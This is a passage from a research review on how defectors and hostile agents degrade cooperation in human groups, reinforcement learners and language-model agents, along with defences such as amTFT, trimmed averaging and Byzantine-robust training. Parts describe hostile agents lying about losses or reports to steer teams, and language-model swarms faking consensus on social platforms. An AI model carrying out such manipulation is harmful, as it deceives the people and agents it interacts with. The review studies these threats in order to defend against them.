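A computer that gives nothing in every round is less flexible than most selfish people. *One bad apple?* (De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2015) used people instead. The experimenters first identified which participants were selfish and which were conditional cooperators, then grouped them in chosen proportions. An early draft, *One Bad Apple* (2009), describes 102 participants playing in groups of three for 15 rounds. To sort the participants, the experimenters asked them how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. People who gave little or nothing in every case counted as selfish.

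In an experiment by De Oliveira and colleagues, groups with more selfish members did worse for two reasons. The selfish members contributed less (direct harm), and their presence lowered the contributions of the conditional cooperators (induced harm). The induced harm grew with the number of selfish members. Telling players how many selfish people were in their group did not change these results.

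One selfish member makes up a third of a group of three, so the experiment shows little about a few defectors in a large group. The selfish members could also choose to contribute, unlike fixed defectors.

### Blaming the newcomer

People may also stop cooperating when nobody new has defected. In *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games*, Grund, Harbring and Thommes (2016) had 224 students play in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the shared pot by 1.6. For the first ten rounds, some players stayed in the same group while others moved to a different group every round. For the next ten rounds, no one changed groups. The table shows the average contribution in tokens.

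| Group in the first ten rounds | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four permanent members | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Three permanent members, one rotating | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Two permanent members, two rotating | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Four rotating members | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Contributions rose in the other groups that had included rotating members, but they fell when three permanent members received one newcomer. The fall began with the permanent members. In round 11, the newcomers gave about as much as people in the groups with two rotating members, while the permanent members gave less. The newcomers' contributions then fell to the permanent members' level.

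The old members also came to expect less from one another. Their expectations fell from 5.6 tokens in the first ten rounds to 3.6 in the next ten, while their expectations of the rotating member hardly changed, from 3.6 to 3.8.

Grund and colleagues think the old members blamed the newcomer for the low contributions of the first ten rounds. To test this, they ran two more conditions with the same kind of group. In one, they told the old members that the newcomer had rotated among other groups and had never played with them. Contributions were considerably higher than the original 3.1. In the other, the old members knew that the newcomer had been a permanent member of a different group. Contributions averaged 9.3, the highest in the study.

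The old members' suspicion had some basis. In the first ten rounds, rotating members of these groups gave 2.9 tokens on average and permanent members gave 5.3. But the newcomer might be any of several people who had passed through the group, and newcomers' first contributions as permanent members were not low. Suspicion also does not easily explain why groups that took in two newcomers did well. These results are less certain than 56 students per condition suggests, because each condition ran in only two sessions and the rotating players connected the groups within a session.

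The result is a strong reason to use the neutral newcomer described earlier when testing a group that includes people. People should hear the same thing about the new member whether it is a defector or a neutral newcomer, because a single sentence about the newcomer's past made a large difference here.

### Does defection spread from person to person?

A defector's neighbours give less, which could make their own neighbours give less in turn. If so, a few defectors could reduce giving even among people they have no direct connection to. Suri and Watts could not determine whether this happens, because in their sessions with planted players who contributed nothing, every person was close to those players and there was nobody farther away to compare with.

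Suri and Watts tested whether cooperation spreads. In 20 further sessions, they placed the four full contributors in two pairs of neighbours, which left some people two steps away from them. Those people gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given when no player was planted, so the extra cooperation stopped at the direct neighbours. People next to two full contributors gave less than people next to one, but more than people next to none. They suspect that a very generous neighbourhood tempts people to free ride. They never grouped zero contributors this way, and defection could well spread further than cooperation.

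Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, looked at both directions. They analysed games in groups of about 20 people, in which a cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. Players had to cooperate with all their neighbours or none. In one type of network, the links never changed. In the other two, the experimenters picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and let one member of each pair make or break their link.

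Jordan and colleagues estimated how a player's chance of switching depended on the neighbours' choices in the previous round. The table converts their estimates into odds, comparing a player whose neighbours all made the same choice with one whose neighbours all made the opposite choice.

| Network | Odds that a cooperator switches, if all neighbours defected | Odds that a defector switches, if all neighbours cooperated |
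|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 10% of pairs updated | 38 times as high | 4.5 times as high |
| 30% of pairs updated | 13 times as high | 4.4 times as high |

Defection spread in all three networks, and players reacted more strongly to defecting neighbours than to cooperating ones. In the fastest-changing network, cooperation did not spread during the first few rounds. Defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps because they hoped to attract new partners. Their neighbours' cooperation made a clear difference only from round five, when players were forming fewer new links.

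Yet overall cooperation held steady only in this network and declined in the other two. Defection can therefore spread between neighbours while the population remains cooperative, as long as enough defectors switch back. Measuring only how often defection spreads does not show whether overall cooperation is declining.

These estimates are weaker evidence of causation than the results from experiments with planted players. Jordan and colleagues planted no defectors, so a player's neighbours may have defected in response to that player, or because they had all been through the same bad rounds. The odds in the table probably reflect some of these effects.

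Whether defection spreads may also depend on what players can see. According to Jordan and colleagues, three earlier experiments on fixed networks found that defection spread but cooperation did not. Players in those experiments saw how much their neighbours earned, and defectors usually earned more. In the games Jordan and colleagues analysed, players saw only their neighbours' choices. Nobody has yet tested the effect of this difference on its own, but the explanation fits what Burton-Chellew and Guérin found about players who see their own earnings.

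### After the defector has gone

A person who has met a defector may treat the next partner worse. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Each person played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a computer program, then ten with a new human partner. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. The researchers told some participants that this first partner was a bot and others that it was a human.

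In the second experiment, constant defection did lower cooperation with the next partner. People who had met the constant defector at first cooperated with their new partner about as much as people who had met the random player. By the fourth round they were cooperating less, and the gap lasted to the end. People who had met a constant cooperator or tit-for-tat started out more cooperative than those who had met the random player, but the difference disappeared by the third round for the constant cooperator and by the fifth for tit-for-tat.

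Because the harm is delayed, a recovery test that lasts only a few rounds after the defector leaves would show none here. The defector also looks less harmful when compared with the random player than it would when compared with a cooperative partner, at least in the early rounds.

The second experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, Harrell and Traeger paired people who had played the same kind of program, so two people who had both just faced a constant defector could amplify the effect when they played each other. In the second, they paired people at random, and the effect was smaller but still there.

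This is the first step in the kind of chain that Suri and Watts could not test. A defector changes one person's behaviour, which then harms someone who never met the defector. But each person here had only one partner at a time, and the chain ended after one step.

### Knowing that the others are bots

People cooperated less with the same program when they believed it was a bot. They also cooperated less with the real person they met afterwards. In the second experiment, having met a supposed bot multiplied the odds of cooperating with the next partner by 0.74, so someone who would otherwise have cooperated in 60% of rounds would cooperate in about 53%.

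The drop was larger in the first experiment, but people who had met a bot in that experiment were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was real. In the second experiment, the two groups did not differ in this doubt, so it cannot explain the smaller drop. Empathy may be part of the reason, because people reported feeling less of it towards a bot before the first game began, and this accounted for some of the later drop.

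People were more patient with a constant defector if they believed it was a bot. By the seventh round of the first experiment, they were cooperating more with a defecting bot than with a defecting human. They also took more advantage of a bot that always cooperated. However, Harrell and Traeger found no sign that a defecting bot had done less damage than a defecting human once participants moved on to a real person.

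Telling people that a hostile agent is software may therefore make them retaliate less while it is present, but there is no evidence that the label protects the next person they deal with. The label also leads people to treat well-behaved bots worse. The programs in these experiments could not talk, and Harrell and Traeger point out that a chatbot might have a different effect.

In a larger group, telling people that they are playing with bots may hardly change their choices. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people each play 11 rounds with 20 scripted bots and told only half of them what they were playing with. The people who knew formed different beliefs about the other players, but their choices differed from those of the people who didn't know by only about one percentage point.

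Participants played a minority game, in which the less common move earns more. The share of bots cooperating rose from 10% to 90%, so a player did best by cooperating early and defecting late. About half of the participants shifted toward defection. Another 30% shifted toward cooperation, following the majority, which earned them less. The remaining 20% did not change.

This resembles the hawk-dove game from the previous section, where fixed defectors made residents who followed payoffs closely cooperate more and residents who copied others cooperate less. A human group apparently contains both kinds of resident, so its response to defectors depends on the mixture. The 30% figure may overstate how many people herd, though. Verginer and colleagues deliberately made the rule hard to see by presenting the game as a prisoner's dilemma with a bonus, and some people may have defected early only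 because they had not yet worked out the rule.

The two studies of labels differ in the game, the number of opponents and what the bots did, so it is unclear which difference makes the label matter. Anyone who adds software agents to a human group should run the test with and without the label.

### Bots on online platforms

Cause is much harder to establish on a social network, where people and bots find one another for many reasons, than in an experiment that randomly assigns who meets a defector. A study may show that bots were present, that people were exposed to them, or that people changed their behaviour because of them. People often repeat evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the next.

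In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico measured presence and exposure in nearly 4 million Twitter posts by almost 1 million users around the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017. Bots were at the edges of the network and aimed their messages at influential people in both camps. They sent supporters of independence a great deal of violent content.

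Researchers can only estimate the presence of bots in a study like this, because they have to infer from an account's activity whether a person runs it. The exposure finding is also not evidence that the messages made anyone angrier or changed a vote. The bots may have joined conversations that were already heated.

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross et al., 2019) simulates the spiral of silence, the theory that people keep quiet when they believe most others disagree with them, and adds bots that never fall silent. In the simulation, when the network was highly polarised, bots making up 2% to 4% of participants were enough to tip the visible opinion in about two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and how densely the network was connected.

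Suppose 50 people hold one view, 50 hold the opposite view, and four bots join the first side. The first side now has 54 of the 104 participants. If a few people on the other side notice that they are outnumbered and stop posting, the first side's share of active participants grows, and more of its opponents fall silent. The network may end up looking almost unanimous although 50 people still privately disagree. This resembles the earlier example of a bad convention replacing a good one, with the bots acting as the agents that never change. The number of bots needed depends on how readily people fall silent, which is an assumption in the simulation.

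Schroeder and colleagues go further in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (first appeared in 2025), warning that groups of language-model agents could coordinate, infiltrate communities and fake a consensus. Unlike older bots, which mostly repeated scripted messages, these agents could adapt to the people they talk to. The paper does not measure an attack that changed how a population behaved.

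The Twitter study measured exposure, the model simulated an effect, and the swarm paper is a warning about a future one. None of the three shows that bots changed people's behavior. A platform could test that by hiding suspected bots from a random sample of users and comparing those users' later behavior with everyone else's.

The situations in these studies also differ from social dilemmas. A bot that posts abuse is not withholding a contribution to a shared pot, and someone who falls silent has not necessarily stopped cooperating. But on the platforms, as in the laboratory games, people judge what is normal by what they see, and a few agents can distort what they see.

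### What carries over to artificial learners

The designs of these experiments apply to artificial agents better than their numerical results do. An experimenter can place scripted defectors at chosen positions among artificial agents, as Suri and Watts did among people, and keep some residents far enough away to show whether defection spreads. It is also easy to give language-model agents the same partner labeled either "human" or "bot", then pair them with a new partner, as Harrell and Traeger did. None of the experiments above used language models as residents. These models learn from human writing and may have picked up some of the same habits, but only testing a particular model can show which ones.

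The size of the effects in people depends on reactions that software may lack. People resent being exploited, feel less empathy for machines than for other people, and blame newcomers, but a Q-learner that tracks only its own rewards does none of these things.

Yet a defector can also affect how the same learner treats its next partner for a different reason. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, mutual cooperation earns 4, exploiting a cooperator earns 3, mutual defection earns 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent has a learning rate of 0.1, ignores future rewards and always picks the action with the higher estimate. After a long time among cooperators, its estimates are 4 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. It then plays a fixed defector for ten rounds.

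| After round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 2.92 | 3.00 | Defect |
| 9 | 2.36 | 2.31 | Cooperate |
| 10 | 2.13 | 2.31 | Defect |

If a steady cooperator now replaces the defector, the agent defects, earns 3 and raises its estimate for defecting. It never cooperates again unless it explores, although cooperating would earn 4. If the defector had left one round earlier, the agent would have cooperated with the new partner, earned 4 and kept cooperating. People's behavior in the spillover experiments diverged over several rounds, but this agent either recovers completely or not at all, depending on when the defector leaves.

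How an artificial agent treats new partners after meeting a defector depends on its memory. An agent that keeps separate estimates for each partner would not punish a newcomer for what somebody else did. A language model with fixed weights and no notes would also start afresh, while one that keeps notes could treat every later partner as a defector. Experimenters can't delete a person's memory of the defector to see whether it caused the loss of cooperation, but they can run the same software agent with and without that memory. The spillover is the difference in how the agent treats its next partner in the two runs.

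## Building agents that withstand exploitation

An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, but always defecting gives up the benefits of cooperation. Kinder goals do not solve this problem. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that agents with a built-in dislike of unequal rewards remain vulnerable to exploitation. A resident agent needs a policy that cooperates with cooperators and limits what other agents can take.

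### Punish just enough, then forgive

Tit-for-tat does this when every move is plainly cooperation or defection. In a game such as Coins, the original version of the CoinGame described earlier, a player only moves up, down, left or right, so there is no single move to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such games. Their method, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), works like this:

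1. Before the game, the agent trains two policies by playing against a copy of itself. The cooperative policy maximises the two players' total reward, and the selfish policy maximises the agent's own.
2. The agent starts the game with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations start from the partner's actual move and half from the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
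3. The agent adds up these gains and keeps cooperating while the total stays below a threshold.
4. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the lost cooperation costs the partner more than α times what it gained, with α greater than 1.
5. The agent resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

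In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a partner gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. With α = 1.5, one round of punishment is enough. A fixed defector then alternates between earning 4 and 1, averaging 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. The amTFT agent averages 0.5, compared with 1 if it always defected. With α = 5, punishment lasts three rounds, so the defector averages 1.75 and the agent 0.75. The agent always loses something to a fixed defector because it keeps returning to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to reduce this loss.

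They also prove that even an all-knowing partner does best by cooperating with an amTFT agent, but the proof rests on several assumptions. The agent must know both policies and their values exactly, with no noise in the game. All cooperative policies must be compatible with one another and split the total reward in the same way. The selfish policy must be the partner's best reply during a punishment. Finally, in every situation, a permanent switch to mutual defection must reduce the partner's total reward by more than its largest possible gain from one deviation, divided by the discount factor.

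The table shows the average scores in Coins.

| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

An amTFT agent's partner earns about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. amTFT only partly protects against exploitation, since a defector still earns 32 from an amTFT agent and only 2 from another defector. A hostile agent that does not care about its own score could keep defecting at the amTFT agent's expense.

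Judging the partner by its gains instead of its moves was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defected permanently once its partner departed from the exact cooperative policy. Two such agents scored only 2 each, because harmless differences in how they moved triggered the defection.

The evidence is weaker in the other test game, a version of Pong in which a player gains one point for scoring and the opponent loses two. According to the paper's summary, a partner of amTFT scores 2.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, but in the full results the partner scores −4 whether it cooperates or defects.

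In another experiment, a new selfish learner trained against a partner with a fixed strategy in Coins. It learned to take every coin when the partner always cooperated or always defected. When the partner played amTFT, the learner learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this in Pong because training was unstable. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover only two players at a time, and this selfish learner is the only adaptive exploiter they tested.

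### Reciprocity as a reward

An amTFT agent has to learn what cooperation looks like before it meets its partner. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, removed this requirement with agents called Reciprocators, which learn to reciprocate while their partners are also learning. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance B of how the two players have affected each other:

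B(t) = B(t − 1) + (partner's influence on the agent) − (agent's influence on the partner).

A player's influence is the difference between the other player's expected return after the move it made and the expected return averaged over the moves it usually makes. On top of the game's own reward, the Reciprocator receives a bonus:

bonus(t) = B(t − 1) × (agent's influence on the partner at time t).

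If the partner has done harm and the balance is −2, the Reciprocator receives a bonus of 2 for a move that lowers the partner's reward by 1, and a penalty of 2 for a move that raises it by 1. When the balance is positive, it receives a bonus for helping instead.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation scores about −1 and mutual defection about −2. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator scored −1.03 and the learner scored −1.06. The Reciprocator also resisted opponent shaping. A shaper scored −0.65 against an ordinary learner, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, the shaper scored −0.98 and the Reciprocator scored −1.06.

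These tests involved two players and no fixed defectors. In one experiment, an ordinary learner became so predictable that its measured influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator was then driven mainly by its selfish reward, and it exploited its partner until the partner began to defect more. A fixed defector is completely predictable, so under the same definition of influence, its measured influence should also approach zero. The Reciprocator would probably still defect, because defecting earns more reward against a defector, but it would have little extra reason to punish.

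### Cooperating around the defectors

In a larger population, cooperators may not need to reform the defectors if they can cooperate with each other. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) introduces agents that learn to share their losses. Each agent adds part of its loss to the other agents' training objectives, so they partly learn to reduce it too. It starts by keeping 99% of its loss for itself, and tries a different split only when the loss it is trained to reduce rises.

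Gemp and colleagues prove that in one kind of prisoner's dilemma, D3C agents do better than defectors, which they call mavericks. In this game, each of n players chooses a separate level of cooperation towards every other player. Each player wants the others to cooperate with it at level 1, but prefers to give nothing itself and prefers that the others give one another nothing. Its loss is the sum of the squared distances from these wishes. If everyone defects, each player loses n − 1. If m players defect and the remaining r = n − m minimise their combined loss, each cooperator loses

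m + (r − 1)²/r,

which is 1 − 1/r less than if everyone defected. The table applies this to ten players, who would each lose 9 if all defected. The defectors' losses follow from the same loss function.

| Defectors | Cooperator's loss | Defector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | none present |
| 2 | 8.13 | 9.88 |
| 5 | 8.20 | 9.80 |
| 8 | 8.50 | 9.50 |

Two cooperators among eight defectors still gain by working together, but this depends heavily on the game. In this one, cooperators can give defectors nothing and still give each other just as much, which is impossible with a shared pot. Defectors also lose when others cooperate among themselves, whereas in the public goods game they profit. The proof assumes that the defectors never change their strategies and that the D3C agents find the best outcome for their subgroup. Gemp and colleagues did not test the result in a simulation with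 defectors.

Loss sharing may also create a new weakness. An agent can pass its loss to others, and Gemp and colleagues note that the others cannot refuse it. A hostile agent that joined the scheme could pass its entire loss to the residents, who would then learn to serve its interests. It could also lie about the size of its loss.

### Dropping the extreme reports

In trimmed averaging, each agent drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. This limits the damage from false reports, such as those one stubborn agent used to mislead a whole team in Figura and colleagues' attack.

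Suppose nine residents report 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, which average 10, and a hostile agent reports 100. The plain average of all ten reports is 19, and further exchanges would pull the residents towards 100, as in the earlier example. With trimming, the residents drop the lowest and highest reports, 8 and 100, and the other eight average 10.25. At the next exchange, all nine residents report 10.25, they drop the 100 again, and their estimate stays the same. If the hostile agent had reported 0 at the start, the trimmed average would have been 9.75. Whatever it reports, the first trimmed average stays between 9.75 and 10.25.

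Dropping one report from each end does not protect the average from two hostile agents. Suppose a second hostile agent replaces a resident that reported 10. If the new agent also reports 100, the trimmed average rises to 21.5. Dropping two reports from each end brings it back to 10.5. In general, agents must drop f reports from each end to withstand f hostile agents. With ten reports, f can be at most four, because dropping five from each end would leave none.

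That limit applies only if everyone hears the same reports. If hostile agents can send each resident a different message, they must make up less than a third of the group, which means at most three in a group of ten. Suppose a group of ten has four hostile agents, three residents whose estimate is 0 and three whose estimate is 10. The hostile agents tell every resident that its own estimate is right. Counting its own estimate, a resident at 0 has seven 0s and three 10s, drops four from each end and stays at 0. Residents at 10 stay at 10 in the same way, so the two sides never agree. If a resident at 10 replaces one of the hostile agents, residents need to drop only three from each end. Those at 0 then keep three 0s and one 10 and move to the average, 2.5, so the gap starts to close.

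Trimming can also discard accurate reports. If only one resident can see that the fish are nearly gone, the others will drop its warning as an extreme report. Trimming protects only residents' beliefs, so it doesn't stop an agent from openly taking too many fish.

### Training with possible traitors

Li, Guo and colleagues, who showed that one hostile member could mislead a team through its actions alone, also worked on a defence in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023). They train a team in which any member may be a traitor. Engineers call a component Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including the most harmful. In a Bayesian game, players have hidden types, which here are ally and traitor. The traitor learns to do as much damage as possible, while the others learn policies that depend on how likely they think each teammate is to be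 a traitor.

For example, suppose a teammate has a 10% chance of being a traitor, and that allies act unhelpfully 10% of the time and traitors 70%. After one unhelpful act, the probability that the teammate is a traitor rises to 44%, and after two in a row to 84%. A trained agent can therefore forgive a single mistake but stop relying on a teammate that keeps failing.

The method is for teams with a common reward, where an ally has no reason to do harm. In a social dilemma, a self-interested resident may also defect, so defection is weaker evidence of a traitor. Even if the residents identified the traitor correctly, they would still have an incentive to exploit one another.

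### When retaliation backfires

Retaliation works badly when agents make mistakes. If one of two amTFT agents defects by accident, they can fall into the same kind of feud as two tit-for-tat players, because each counts the other's punishment as a new defection. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with a threshold of zero, they average 2 a round instead of 3 if punishments last one round, and 1.5 if they last three. A longer punishment deters a real defector better but reduces payoffs more in a feud.

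With a threshold slightly above 1, an agent would not punish the first accident, but a hostile partner could also defect once without punishment. In Coins, two amTFT agents scored 63 each, compared with 68 each for two pure cooperators, so false alarms and feuds lowered their scores only slightly there.

Retaliation also harms bystanders when the group shares a pot. In the ten-player public goods game, every other player loses 3 points when a resident withholds its 10 tokens for one round. Cancelling the 7 points a defector gains in one round therefore takes three rounds of withholding, during which the eight bystanders lose 72 points in total. The punisher keeps its tokens and gains 7 points each round, as a defector would, so the other residents may start punishing it as well.

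Language-model agents can get into feuds without any planted defector. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games in groups of two or three for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
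| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues report that a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The 18 include some small declines, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in a trust game. None of the seven models is close to the current frontier.

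The content of the history reduced cooperation, not its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all but the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. An amTFT agent resets its tally after each punishment, but a language model with a full transcript still has every old defection and reprisal in its context.

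A shorter memory makes agents more forgiving but also easier to exploit. In one public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a two-round memory cooperated 33 percentage points more often than its two partners, which had 80-round memories. Liu and colleagues call this resilience, but if the partners had been hostile, it would have been exploitation. Agents with short memories are also easier to convert to a bad convention, as an earlier example showed. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting or summaries of past rounds but did not test either.

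After Mistral-7B was trained on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, its cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to almost 100% when 80 rounds were visible. However, 98% of the reasoning examples that passed the filter ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more. The test included no defector, so we can't tell from this result whether the model learned to maintain cooperation or became easier to exploit.

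### Do current language models respond to defectors?

The failures above come from agents that respond too strongly to defection, but some language models may barely respond to it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested five commercially available models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, can give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the pool falls short, all players lose whatever they have left with a probability that the experimenters set in advance.

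In one condition, a model played with five scripted partners that never contributed. The model could not reach the target alone, so every unit it gave was wasted. The table compares its average contribution in these games with its average when playing with copies of itself.

| Model | Among copies of itself | Beside five defectors, while the target still seemed possible | Beside five defectors, after it became impossible |
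|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Three of the models respond to defectors. If a player gives 2 units a round alongside five defectors, the target becomes impossible after six rounds, when the player has given 12 units. Claude and GPT gave less than that, so they must have started to withdraw earlier. Gemini gave slightly more, which suggests that it reacted to the target becoming impossible rather than to the defectors. Qwen gave more than usual, 29.9 units in all, and both Qwen and Grok kept giving after the outcome was settled. The experimenters did not display the running total, so some of these late contributions may be arithmetic mistakes.

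The size of the risk mattered much less than the partners' behaviour. Across partners that always gave 0, 2 or 4, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with that behaviour.

Five defectors in a group of six is an extreme test, and Huynh and colleagues did not test a group with only one scripted defector. Their closest test put one Qwen agent with five Gemini agents. Qwen usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. All-Gemini groups always reached the target of 120, but these mixed groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If the five Gemini agents give exactly 20 each and Qwen gives 18, the pool ends at 118 and the group misses the target.

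Retaliation cannot prevent this, because no round is left in which to punish. The group needs a margin. It would have succeeded if one resident had given 2 extra units in any earlier round. Groups of Claude or Grok agents, which tend to give more than an equal share, still succeeded after the same late defection. Grok's margin was so large, though, that its groups gave away most of what they were trying to protect.

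Asking a model what it would do can't replace testing it. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified whether contributing or keeping everything paid better at a given level of risk. But in the game, they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

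## Rules that contain defectors: partner choice, reputation and punishment

When agents share a common pot, a resident that retaliates against a defector also hurts bystanders, and some language models barely react to defectors. Whoever runs the group can let members choose their partners, tell them what others have done, fine defectors, or expel them, without having to rely on the residents' own policies.

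### Cutting ties with defectors

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested partner choice in groups of 16 people playing 30 rounds. Each person started with links to about four others. In each round, a person either cooperated with all their neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them and paid nothing. After each round, the experimenters picked 5% of all pairs at random and let one member of each pair break their link, or create one if they had none. That person knew whether the other had cooperated in the last round.

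In most conditions, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. Some of these bots always cooperated and offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link with another person, which raised the share of pairs that could change their link from 5% to 16%. The table shows how often people cooperated, averaged over eight groups per condition.

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
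|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To create a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The payoffs help explain why introductions backfired. Each round, a cooperator earns 5 cents from a link with another cooperator but loses 5 cents from a link with a defector, who earns 10. The bots introduced everyone, including defectors, to cooperators, so cooperators ended up with more neighbours who exploited them.

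When a cooperator cuts a link to a defector, the cooperator saves 5 cents a round and the defector loses 10. Shirado and Christakis found that people cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did, and less when they had more neighbours. Losing a defecting neighbour raises that share and leaves fewer neighbours, and both changes favour cooperation, even in someone who has been defecting.

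This was the only condition in which cooperators formed clusters and eventually earned more than defectors. A cooperator whose n neighbours all cooperate earns 5n cents a round, while a defector with m cooperating neighbours earns 10m cents. The defector therefore earns less if it has fewer than half as many cooperating neighbours as the cooperator.

Bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, without offering to change any links, did not stop the decline in cooperation. A person with four human neighbours and one bot saves 25 cents a round by defecting. If a tit-for-tat bot retaliates, the person loses 10 cents but still comes out 15 cents ahead. An always-cooperating bot never retaliates. Neither kind of bot separates cooperators from the people exploiting them.

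More chances to change partners kept cooperation steady even when the bots picked people at random. This fits Jordan and colleagues' earlier finding that cooperation held up only in their fastest-changing network. The groups whose bots offered to cut links started with the least cooperation, by chance, so part of their rise could be a return toward the average. But they ended well above 68.2%, the average starting level across the experiment.

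Cutting links at first left people with fewer neighbours to exchange money with, but by the last round they had about as many links as people in the groups without bots.

Introductions can help when well timed. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis gave each group a single bot with five links. It left neighbours who defected and sought out cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour was linked to a defector, the bot offered to cut that link. If all the neighbour's other contacts cooperated, it offered an introduction to another cooperator. Cooperation improved significantly compared with groups without bots, although introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's actions.

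The defectors in these groups were ordinary participants rather than planted ones, and many of them changed their behaviour. A fixed defector would lose its links but never reform, and it could create new links whenever the experimenters picked it to do so, so its links would have to be cut repeatedly. The bots also always had access to each person's last action. Telling people which neighbours were bots did not weaken the effect.

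### Learners that choose their partners

Reinforcement learners can learn on their own to avoid defectors. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's last move, chose a partner and played one game. The chosen agent could not refuse.

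Agents paired at random learned to defect. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, then learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. After about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell as agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. By 10,000 episodes, about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. After 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents had learned tit-for-tat.

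After a tit-for-tat agent punished a defector, other agents chose it less often because its last move was a defection. Agents that always cooperated had no defections on their record and, for part of the training, earned the most. One remedy is Heller and Mohlin's record, which shows a move only if the other player cooperated, so punishing a defector's move doesn't appear on it.

Partner choice also depended on how much the agents explored. Too much exploration reduced overall cooperation, while agents that explored too little had still not learned to cooperate after twice as many episodes.

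Anastassacos and colleagues planted no fixed defectors, but the payoffs show how one would fare in a population that had learned to cooperate. No other agent would choose it as a partner, so it would play only the one game a round that it started, earning 4 from an unconditional cooperator or 1 from a tit-for-tat player. A cooperator plays about two games a round and earns 6, which is more than the defector would earn even if it always found an unconditional cooperator.

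The defector would also do little direct harm here, because its games are added to the residents' other games and never lower their scores. It would do more harm if each agent could play only a limited number of games, because a game with the defector would then replace a game with a cooperator.

### Reputation among language models

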